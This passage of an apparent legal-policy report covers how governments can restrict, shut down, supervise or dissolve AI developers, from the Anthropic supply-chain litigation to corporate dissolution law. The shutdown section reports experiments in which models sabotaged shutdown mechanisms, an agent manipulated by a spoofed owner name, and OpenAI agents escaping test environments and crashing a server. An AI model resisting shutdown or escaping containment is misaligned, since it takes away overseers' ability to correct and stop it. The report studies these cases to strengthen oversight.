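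To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. In August, Lin found that the government had not proved this.

The officials' words were the main evidence. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and the Pentagon's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Their conduct also didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had just threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and a day after the designation the official who wrote the memorandum told Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

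Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken the statute's rules. The Pentagon had to explain to Congress which milder measures it had considered, but in its letters it only asserted that none was available. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The Pentagon instead used one by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin cancelled the designation and made the injunction permanent.

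The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the second designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude under the statute by training it to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority did not think the word required a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to reach an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain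 Risk Designation*.

The judges also disagreed about the facts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and might later send the Pentagon updates. Lin had found that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it, which makes the risk much less specific to Anthropic.

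The two outcomes are partly compatible. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude in its own systems, but not why a company that sells boots to the military should have to stop buying Claude for its accounts department. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by the start of December, and the designation under the second statute remains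 in force in the meantime. The government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold in August and does not appear to have been decided since.

### Keeping safety findings apart from political disputes

The supply-chain dispute made the June export order harder to defend, even though a different department issued it for a different stated reason. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. A developer could use both facts to argue that the safety finding was a pretext, and the government could lose on that ground even if the model is dangerous.

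An agency can protect itself against a claim of retaliation by giving the decision to people who have no part in contract talks or political disputes with the company. The testers should run the same tests on rival models and sign their findings before anyone discusses a remedy. Officials should say nothing in public about the company's motives or opinions. Before issuing the order, the agency should also record what it would do if a company on good terms with the administration had the same test results, because a judge in a retaliation case will ask a similar question.

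The D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that a government action can survive hostile statements if the government has an independent reason for it. But the judges were reviewing what the military buys, and they might well give less deference to an order that stops a company from selling to the public.

### Writing an order that survives review

The order itself should be short enough for a judge to read on the first day. The agency can copy the model version, the notice it gave, its reasons for rejecting milder measures and the conditions for lifting the order from the file it prepared before acting. The order should also:

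1. Quote the words of the statute that cover the model and explain how the facts fit each one.
2. Make exceptions for repair, testing and published research.
3. Summarise the evidence in unclassified form, and put only what must stay secret in a sealed annex.
4. Explain why the order covers this model and not its closest rivals.
5. Set a date for a prompt hearing before someone who did not issue the order.
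6. Make each restriction separate, so that a judge who strikes down a ban on foreign employees can leave a filter on weapons help in force.

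## Carrying out a shutdown and lifting it

Several companies usually have to act to carry out a shutdown order, because each controls part of what has to stop. Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" for this reason. He describes stopping as an institution with four dimensions: what people are technically able to stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. An escalator is a simple case, because anyone can see the danger and press the button. With an AI agent, the company that notices the danger may have no authority to act, and the one that does may control only part of the system.

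### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study of AI incidents, mentioned earlier, tested this theory. He set aside 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the database to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the other 1,400. Each model read the reports without seeing the other's answers and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

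Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, about 80%. In the other 241, a company withdrew the system 76 times, an agency ordered a halt 58 times, a court did so 41 times, and a platform or cloud provider cut the system off 34 times. A technical cutoff built into the system worked in only 32 cases.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed to carry it out was missing. In 506 of those, legal or institutional authority was missing. In 30 of the 35 such cases involving autonomous agents, however, the technical means were missing. New legal powers would therefore do little to stop agents unless companies also had to build the technical means.

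These figures are rough. The two models gave the same answer on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on feasibility in only about 60%. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had set in advance and his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases where the models agreed, and changed five. One coding rule classifies deepfakes and similar content as a problem of missing legal authority, and Claude cited it in 331 of the 506 cases. The database also tends to miss stops that quietly prevented harm, so people may stop dangerous systems more often than it suggests.

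The definition of a stop is hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash as a stop, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one ran into a child.

His survey of forty AI governance instruments found seven with binding stopping requirements. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The survey has a similar limit because it leaves out laws written for other purposes, such as the export law that the Commerce Department used in June, so it understates what governments can do in practice.

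### Where to intervene

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs an ordinary program to read that text and carry out instructions such as sending an email or running a command. Stopping the model and stopping the program are separate tasks, and Perez identifies six places to act.

| Where to act | What stops | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New answers and instructions | Instructions the model has already given | The developer |
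| The agent's access to tools | Use of that tool or account | The agent may find another route | The business running the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | That copy of the program | Someone can start it again elsewhere | The business or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | Requests to the model | Agent programs with tasks under way | The developer |
| The chips | Computing on those chips | Chips that users already have, unless they contain built-in controls | The chip maker or a regulator |
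| The power supply | The equipment | Effects on other systems | The utility or data centre |

No existing instrument in Perez's survey covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. A stop at any of the six places does not undo completed payments or sent emails. He therefore proposes a delay before certain irreversible actions, so that a person could still cancel them.

### The operation, step by step

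The exact order depends on the danger, but a full shutdown of a hosted model would normally involve these steps:

1. The developer lists every copy of the weights, including backups, customised versions and the intermediate versions it saved during training. Cloud providers check the list against their own records.
2. The developer, cloud providers and business customers copy their logs to storage that the agents can't alter. They do this early because cutting the power can corrupt the logs.
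3. Hospitals, utilities and other essential services switch to an older model, another supplier or human staff. The agency gives any service that can't switch in time a short exemption, with the dangerous function blocked.
4. The developer closes the public service and disables customers' access keys. Cloud providers and foreign hosts that offer the model through their own services withdraw it there.
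5. The developer ends open sessions. Business customers stop their agents' programs, revoke the agents' passwords and cancel queued tasks.
6. If the order covers training, the developer stops the run and saves the current version. The cloud provider confirms that its chips are no longer working on it.
7. The developer and the hosts take the remaining copies offline, encrypt them and require two people to approve any access.
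8. Independent testers try to use the model from several accounts and countries. Inspectors compare the list of copies with storage records and chip use.
9. Each company gives the agency a signed statement of what it stopped, when it did so and what it could not stop.

If an attack is under way, the developer should close access immediately, while others save the logs and move the hospitals.

The companies that share an AI deployment may not cooperate to stop it, and Perez found no law that obliges them to. He compares this with the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together, but one participant recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have left. Perez recommends a shutdown plan, agreed before the AI is released, that binds every company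 whose help would be needed to stop it.

Companies also need a way to check that a stop command is genuine. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an AI agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrator rights. If a company called a known number at the agency to confirm the command, that would prevent the simplest version of this trick.

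A shutdown also shouldn't depend on telling the model to stop. Perez cites experiments in which some models, in order to finish a task, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in their standing instructions. These were artificial tests, and only two of the 1,213 real incidents he covers involved resistance. Revoking a password, by contrast, works whether or not the model cooperates, as long as the model can't restore it or find another.

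### Choosing how much to stop

Blocking one capability is enough if the dangerous requests differ clearly from ordinary ones and testers can't get round the filter. Biology is probably easier to filter than cybersecurity, where a request to repair a flaw can look much like a request to exploit one. If the filters keep failing, the whole model has to be shut down. A full shutdown may also be necessary if the model acts outside its instructions, because filtering customers' requests doesn't address that danger.

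A developer can restrict a class of users only if it knows who its users are, which is why the June order ended up affecting everyone. When a business customer runs many agents, the developer may also be unable to tell who is behind each request.

Another option is to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes machine unlearning, which tries to cancel the effect of particular training data, and methods that edit a model directly to remove a harmful concept. A developer could offer the modified model as an alternative to permanent suspension. Before anyone relies on it, testers should try to recover the knowledge with clever prompts and further training.

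The order should also cover modified versions of the model, so that the developer can't release a lightly changed copy under another name. Apple's dispute with Epic Games shows how a company can comply in form only. A judge ordered Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links, but it charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen, which the judge found was designed to put users off. The judge held Apple in contempt and an appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court will now decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating only the spirit of an order.

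### Keeping or destroying the weights

During an investigation, the developer should normally keep the weights, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require. Testers need them to reproduce the original finding, and the developer needs them to challenge that finding or develop a fix. A developer that deletes a model after learning of a lawsuit could face penalties for destroying evidence.

The Federal Trade Commission has done the opposite in cases about wrongly obtained data. According to the FTC, Everalbum promised to delete the photographs of users who closed their accounts but kept them indefinitely. The 2021 order required the company to destroy those photographs and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from users' biometric information, as quoted in Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

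JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this an "important course correction". In earlier cases, Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept the models they had derived from the data. Chopra argued that a fine alone lets a company keep what it gained by breaking the law.

The second order, in 2024, concerned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to Perez, it required the company to delete the photographs and videos it had collected for its facial-recognition system and any models derived from them. It also banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops and online for five years. The ban is the more useful precedent for a dangerous model, because a court can stop a company from using a model without ordering the company to destroy it.

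Both orders relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had deleted everything. Everalbum also had twenty years of reporting and compliance duties. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, Everalbum's first compliance report was due after a year, and the Commission promised to make it public. These measures might be enough for a photo app, but a frontier developer would have far more reason to keep a secret copy.

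Nobody has solved how to verify that a model's weights have been deleted, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI. The weights of the largest leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips. Even if the weights were on secure hardware, extracting them would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

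Keeping the weights is also risky, because every stored copy could be stolen or perhaps one day sold. A good compromise is to destroy the surplus copies and keep one or two in sealed storage that the developer can't open alone. The court can decide whether to destroy the remaining copies once the investigation is over, when a mistaken deletion is less likely.

### The same order against two models

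Suppose an agency orders a full shutdown of a hosted model. The figures here are hypothetical. There are 1,000 copies of the weights, nearly all on servers that the developer or a US cloud provider controls. Foreign hosts have 50, and 40 of those go offline because the hosts' contracts with the developer require it. Thieves have another 10.

In the second case, the developer published the same weights ten days before the order, and people have since downloaded them 19,000 times. Identifiable US companies hold 1,000 of these copies and take 800 of them offline. Foreign and anonymous users hold the other 18,000.

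| Who holds the copies | Hosted model: copies | Hosted model: stopped | Open-weight model: copies | Open-weight model: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| US cloud providers | 340 | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| Foreign hosts | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Thieves | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Identifiable US downloaders | – | – | 1,000 | 800 |
| Foreign and anonymous downloaders | – | – | 18,000 | 0 |
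| Total | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 20,000 | 1,780 (8.9%) |

If downloads arrived at a steady rate and the agency had acted after one day, the order would have reached about 37% of the open-weight copies. It would have missed more than 1,800 others, and their holders could have made further copies. Cloud providers could search their servers for the published file by its digital fingerprint, but a user who changes the weights slightly also changes the fingerprint.

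The 98% for the hosted model is also less reassuring because the ten stolen copies, which have no filters or monitoring, could account for most of the remaining danger. But an order against the open-weight model may do more good than the 8.9% figure indicates. Many people use open models through a hosting service because they lack the chips or the skill to run them, and those services can withdraw the model.

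A US order might not bind a foreign host that has no business in the United States. The agency then needs help from the host's own government, or from the developer if the host depends on the developer's software or updates. Courts disagree about how far their orders should extend abroad. Perez contrasts Canada's Supreme Court, which upheld a worldwide order to remove search results, with the European Union's Court of Justice, which declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case.

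Even a fully effective shutdown can be dangerous if hospitals and utilities depend on the AI. Perez found no law that requires them to be able to provide essential services without AI. He proposes a duty to keep up a minimum level of service, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or keeping the water running. Without that preparation, an agency might have to leave a dangerous model on because too many people depend on it.

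### Losing the ability to stop AI

Barnett argues that governments could permanently lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, most of which are in large data centres that governments could monitor. Running the finished model takes only a few. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every small group of chips that could run it. He therefore concludes that governments should prevent such models from being trained.

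Better training methods also reduce the number of chips that developers need. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. At the high rate, it would need about three in two years. This range is too wide to predict when monitoring large data centres would stop being enough.

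He lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose control and judges five almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a dangerous model and continued progress in training methods. He wants governments to track chips now, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and negotiate mutual inspections with China, so that they could impose a halt later if they decided one was necessary.

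His ratings are his own judgements, and his definition of a dangerous model includes any that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm or to help build another dangerous model. His standard is also much stricter than a court's. He wants near certainty that nobody anywhere can use the model, whereas a month's suspension can be worthwhile if it gives software makers time to repair their systems. But his argument is a strong reason to act before a developer publishes the weights.

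### Lifting the order

Existing AI laws largely leave open how a system can be restarted after a shutdown, so the order itself should specify who may authorise a restart and on what evidence. The repair has to match the reason for the shutdown, such as a better filter if a safeguard failed or stronger containment if a model escaped its test environment. If independent testers can't reproduce the original finding, the agency should lift the order without demanding a repair.

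Testers who work for neither the developer nor the officials who issued the order should check the repair. They should repeat the original attack, try new ones and measure how many harmless requests the new filter blocks. The number of attempts matters. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is p in

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A determined attacker can make far more than 300 attempts, so the developer also needs to detect and block accounts that keep trying. The calculation covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried.

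Access should return in stages, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Vetted network defenders and hospitals might come first, then business customers, then the public. The order should set a condition for each stage, such as two weeks without a serious bypass. Business customers should clear old tasks before restarting their agents, or the agents may resume the work that the shutdown interrupted.

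For some months after the restriction is lifted, the developer should report serious bypasses within a day and let the testers return. The agency should also say in advance what would bring the restriction back, so that a minor jailbreak doesn't restart the whole dispute.

Perez recommends that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. Each renewal should require new tests of the model and its closest rivals, because the rivals may have caught up. An order against an open-weight model may have to end even if the model hasn't been fixed, because once enough copies are in circulation, keeping the developer's download page closed no longer makes anyone safer.

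## Putting a developer under outside control or dissolving it

An injunction leaves the developer's existing directors in charge of obeying it. If they evade orders or can't contain their models, a court may have to supervise the company, replace its management or dissolve it. Supervision is a realistic remedy against an AI developer. Forced dissolution is legally possible, but courts seldom impose it on a company whose main business is lawful.

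### From an agreement to dissolution

In the mildest measure, a company agrees to conditions so that an attorney general will not oppose or sue it. In a stronger one, a judge appoints an independent monitor to inspect the company and report back while its managers stay in charge. A custodian takes over decisions from the board but normally keeps the business running. A receiver can go further and sell the company's property. After dissolution, someone pays the company's debts and distributes what is left.

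Judges usually appoint a monitor as part of an injunction or settlement, so the plaintiff needs a legal claim first. California may have one. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A monitor entitled to read the logs and watch the tests would not have to rely on such answers. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging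 Face Hack* (2026).

California wants injunctions, repayment of unlawful gains and $2,500 from each defendant per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but they would owe far more if the judge counted every misled customer. The state does not appear to have asked for a receiver, but its Unfair Competition Law expressly lets a judge appoint one if necessary to prevent further violations.

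Company law is less helpful, because legislators wrote it mainly for deadlocked boards, fraud and abandoned businesses.

| Remedy | Delaware: who may ask, and on what grounds | California: who may ask, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian, or an extra director to break a deadlock | A shareholder, if shareholders can't elect directors, a split board threatens irreparable injury, or the company has abandoned its business | A director or holders of a third of the votes, if an evenly split board endangers the business |
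| Receiver for a solvent company | Usually a shareholder, for fraud or gross mismanagement that threatens great and imminent loss | The attorney general, to prevent unfair competition; a party to a dissolution case |
| Dissolution at the state's request | The attorney general, for abuse, misuse or nonuse of corporate powers | The attorney general, for serious breaches of corporate statutes, fraudulent abuse of corporate powers and certain other defaults |
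| Dissolution from inside | The board and a majority of shareholders, without having to prove any wrong | Half the directors or holders of a third of the shares, for example for persistent fraud or mismanagement |

Section 284 of Delaware's company law best fits a dangerous developer. The section, *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (Delaware Code, 2023), lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke a company's charter (the document that creates it) for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. The court can then appoint receivers or trustees to wind up the company. An attorney general could argue that a developer misuses its powers if it keeps releasing models that it knows can help people make biological weapons. The developer would answer that no statute prohibits this. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) supports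 the developer's position by describing revocation as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes.

Defying a court would strengthen the state's case. Under the Delaware Code's *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023), a company that disobeys a writ of mandamus (an order to perform a legal duty) for 30 days can face proceedings to forfeit its charter. This covers only writs from Delaware courts, so ignoring a federal or Californian injunction would not trigger it. The attorney general could still cite the defiance as misuse.

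California's procedure is also poorly suited to an emergency. If the company could correct the problem through corporate action, the attorney general must give it 30 days' notice before suing to dissolve it.

### Formed in one state, run from another

Anthropic and both of OpenAI's main entities are Delaware companies with headquarters in San Francisco. The state where a company is formed governs its internal affairs, including its directors' duties, and is normally the only state that can dissolve it. California's *Corporations Code section 1801* therefore lets the state's attorney general sue to dissolve only a "domestic corporation", meaning one formed in California.

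A broader provision, California's *Corporations Code section 1508*, also covers companies from other states. It lets the attorney general seek receivers or dissolution if a company's answer to a complaint is unsatisfactory. But it applies to breaches of the rules on shareholder meetings, voting, records and inspection, and a company doesn't breach those rules by having a dangerous model.

California can still enforce its consumer and nuisance laws against a Delaware company that operates there, and its judges can send a monitor to the company's offices more easily than Delaware's can. Delaware can dissolve the company, but few of the company's staff or computers are within the state's reach. Delaware also earns a large share of its revenue from company fees, so its officials have a reason to be cautious about revoking charters. The two states would need to cooperate, with California supervising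 the business while Delaware deals with the board.

An attorney general also has to identify the right legal entity. According to Platkin LLP, the nonprofits' suit of 12 November names seven defendants, including two SpaceX subsidiaries, for five developers. SpaceX reincorporated from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware could not revoke the parent company's charter.

### The National Rifle Association and the Trump Organization

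New York has sought these severe remedies against two large organisations. In August 2020 its attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights nonprofit incorporated in New York, alleging that executives had spent the group's money on themselves.

In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the dissolution claims but let the rest of the case continue. He accepted that the complaint described serious misconduct, but it was mainly about executives harming the NRA and its members. James had not alleged that the organisation existed primarily to carry out misconduct or could not continue its lawful work. She therefore had not shown the kind of public harm that justifies what he called the "corporate death penalty". He also thought narrower remedies could correct the wrongs, and that dissolution could affect the free speech and assembly of millions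 of members.

A jury later found the NRA's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, liable for millions of dollars. In July 2024 Cohen barred him from the group's management for ten years but declined to appoint a monitor, expecting one to be expensive and disrupt the organisation without enough benefit.

James sued Donald Trump and his property business in September 2022 for inflating the value of its assets to lenders and insurers. Within eight weeks, Justice Arthur Engoron appointed a retired federal judge, Barbara Jones, as monitor. In September 2023 Engoron found fraud, cancelled the defendant companies' business certificates and ordered both sides to propose receivers to manage the companies' dissolution.

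That part of the order never took effect. An appeals judge suspended it in October, and Engoron withdrew it the following February. He considered it unnecessary because he was giving Jones more authority and adding an independent director of compliance inside the business. In August 2025 a state appeals court upheld the fraud finding, the monitoring, and the temporary bans on Trump and his sons running New York companies. It threw out the financial penalty, about half a billion dollars with interest, as excessive. The five judges were badly divided, and two favored a new trial. James then appealed to the state's highest court.

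Neither case binds judges in Delaware or California, but both suggest that a court will protect the lawful part of a business if it can. An AI developer would point to the hospitals, programmers and businesses that use its models. An attorney general would have a stronger argument about public harm than James did, because the victims of a biological or cyber attack would mostly be outsiders. The state would still have to explain why a monitor, new directors or a ban on one model would not be enough.

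Delaware's 2018 dissolution of Backpage.com, an advertising website, shows the kind of case the state can win. According to Open Casebook, the site had repeatedly advertised prostitution and child exploitation. Federal agents had already seized it, and its parent business had pleaded guilty to crimes. By then there was no working business, so dissolution took nothing from lawful users.

### OpenAI's foundation and its promises

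OpenAI Group, which develops the models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group.

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose this structure, after OpenAI accepted conditions. The main ones appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

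- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
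- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its safety information.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaken its own rights.

Neither attorney general can order OpenAI to halt a release under these conditions, because that power belongs to the committee. If the company ignored the committee, California could ask a San Francisco court to enforce the agreement. If the committee saw a dangerous model and did nothing, an attorney general would have to prove that the foundation's directors had breached their duties. Delaware's attorney general could bring that claim because she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

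This structure offers an unusual way to change who controls OpenAI without appointing a receiver. If a court replaced the foundation's directors for breach of duty, the new directors could replace the company's board. Customers might notice little change.

The foundation's independence is in doubt. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits now suing OpenAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Some evidence now points the other way. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), from a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testifying that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and met no resistance.

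The same coalition found no public evidence that the foundation has dedicated staff to oversee the company. The agreement does require the company to supply the people and resources the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board decides any dispute about how much that is. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical assessment. One exception is Kolter, and the other is Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September.

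The Hugging Face intrusion tested the arrangement before Christiano joined. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". They restarted cyber tests on 7 July, three days after agents had crashed an internal server. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether the committee heard about any of this in time. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could probably have demanded a halt, but its part-time directors could only do so if someone told them about the test. An attorney general who renegotiates these conditions should ask for full-time safety staff who report to the committee, and for a duty to report every escape from a test environment within a day.

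### Who can enforce a public benefit

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The trustees can therefore change the company's leadership over time, but they do not run the company, and no attorney general appoints them. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It said that the company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but did not mention whether the public can.

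Members of the public can't enforce the company's balancing duty either. Under the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2% would be worth about $10 billion, so going public would make it far easier for an investor to sue. OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to Lyn's *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (2026).

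Even then, most shareholders would have little reason to sue to force a decision that would reduce their profits. Because directors only have to balance several interests, a judge would probably accept any reasonable balance. OpenAI's stricter rule requires directors to consider only the mission on safety questions, and the foundation can enforce it by removing directors. At Anthropic, outside enforcement would depend mostly on the consumer, nuisance and company laws that apply to any business.

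Other frontier developers belong to much larger groups. Google and Meta also run search engines, advertising and social networks, and a judge is unlikely to dissolve either company over one model. SpaceX keeps its AI business in separate subsidiaries, so a court could in principle dissolve those alone. But the work could continue if the parent company held a copy of the weights or employed the engineers. Against such a developer, a plaintiff should ask for a monitor over the AI division or a receiver whose control is limited to the dangerous model's weights. The order should also bind the parent company, so that it can't move the model to another subsidiary.

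### Government seizure

A president who considered these lawsuits too slow might want to take over a developer directly. President Truman tried something similar in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he lacked the power to do so, because no statute authorised the seizure and his role as commander in chief did not extend to taking private factories to keep them running.

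Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such disputes. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's will. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize businesses in labour disputes and decided against it, so Truman's case fell into the weakest category.

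A president who seized a developer's data centres today would face much the same objection. The Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows confiscation only of certain foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack. Investigators with a search warrant could seize servers as evidence of a crime, but a warrant does not let the government run the company. The government would also owe the developer compensation if it took over the data centres. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court made it pay for losses it had caused while operating a seized coal mine.

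Congress could supply the missing power by letting a regulator replace an AI developer's management after repeated failures to contain its models. It passed a similar law in July 2008, which let a new federal housing regulator take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies. The regulator did so less than six weeks later. An AI regulator would need engineers ready to take over, because a new manager who doesn't know where the weights are or which agents are running could make the danger worse.

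### What remains after the company is gone

Dissolving a developer does not erase the knowledge that made it dangerous. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, a dissolved company continues for at least three years to settle its affairs and dispose of its property, though it may not carry on its old business. That property includes the model weights, so an attorney general who seeks revocation of the charter should also ask for an order that keeps the weights in sealed storage. After dissolution, anyone who shows good cause can ask a court to appoint a receiver, which might allow a safety agency to intervene.

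The staff would also take their skills elsewhere. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers could start work at a rival the next day. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A receiver who dismissed popular managers could face the same threat and lose the people who understand the safeguards.

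Some know-how is already outside the company. Fortune (2025) reported that the restructuring deal let Microsoft keep rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until a panel confirms that AI has reached human-level general ability, whichever comes first. Competitors, some of which may have weaker safeguards, would also take over the dissolved company's customers.

The best argument for keeping dissolution available is that directors who might lose the company will take more care beforehand. The size of that effect depends on whether they believe a court would do it. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and a reckless decision adds a 0.1% chance of dissolution that would wipe out its entire value. The expected loss is

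0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

If the same decision adds a 5% chance of a receivership that would cost the company a tenth of its value, the expected loss is

0.05 × 0.1 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion

With these hypothetical figures, the milder remedy deters five times as much because a judge is more likely to impose it. Both threats could also encourage directors to hide incidents, so an attorney general should treat prompt reporting as a reason for leniency.

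These sums measure shareholders' losses, but the people who decide whether to run a dangerous test may care more about their own careers. The New York courts barred LaPierre for ten years and Trump for three without closing either organisation. A similar ban on executives who knowingly ignored a containment failure would let hospitals and other customers keep using the model, and directors would have good reason to believe a court might impose it.

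## Insolvency and the fate of the model weights

Even a court unwilling to dissolve an AI developer can unintentionally bankrupt it with a long suspension, which cuts revenue while salaries, loan payments and computing contracts continue. A hypothetical developer with $12 billion in cash, $3 billion in monthly revenue and $3.5 billion in monthly spending loses $0.5 billion a month and can last two years. If an order suspends the model that brings in 80% of its revenue, the developer loses $2.9 billion a month and runs out of cash in about four months.

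On these figures, the company could survive an order as short as the 19-day one of June 2026, which would cost it about $1.5 billion in revenue, but a suspension as long as the Boeing 737 MAX grounding would bankrupt it. The company could save money by stopping its training runs, though developers often commit to buying computing power years ahead. Fines add up more slowly, since the highest in the AI Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day, comes to $600 million a month. A single damages judgment after a catastrophe could bankrupt the company.

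### Why damages deter too little

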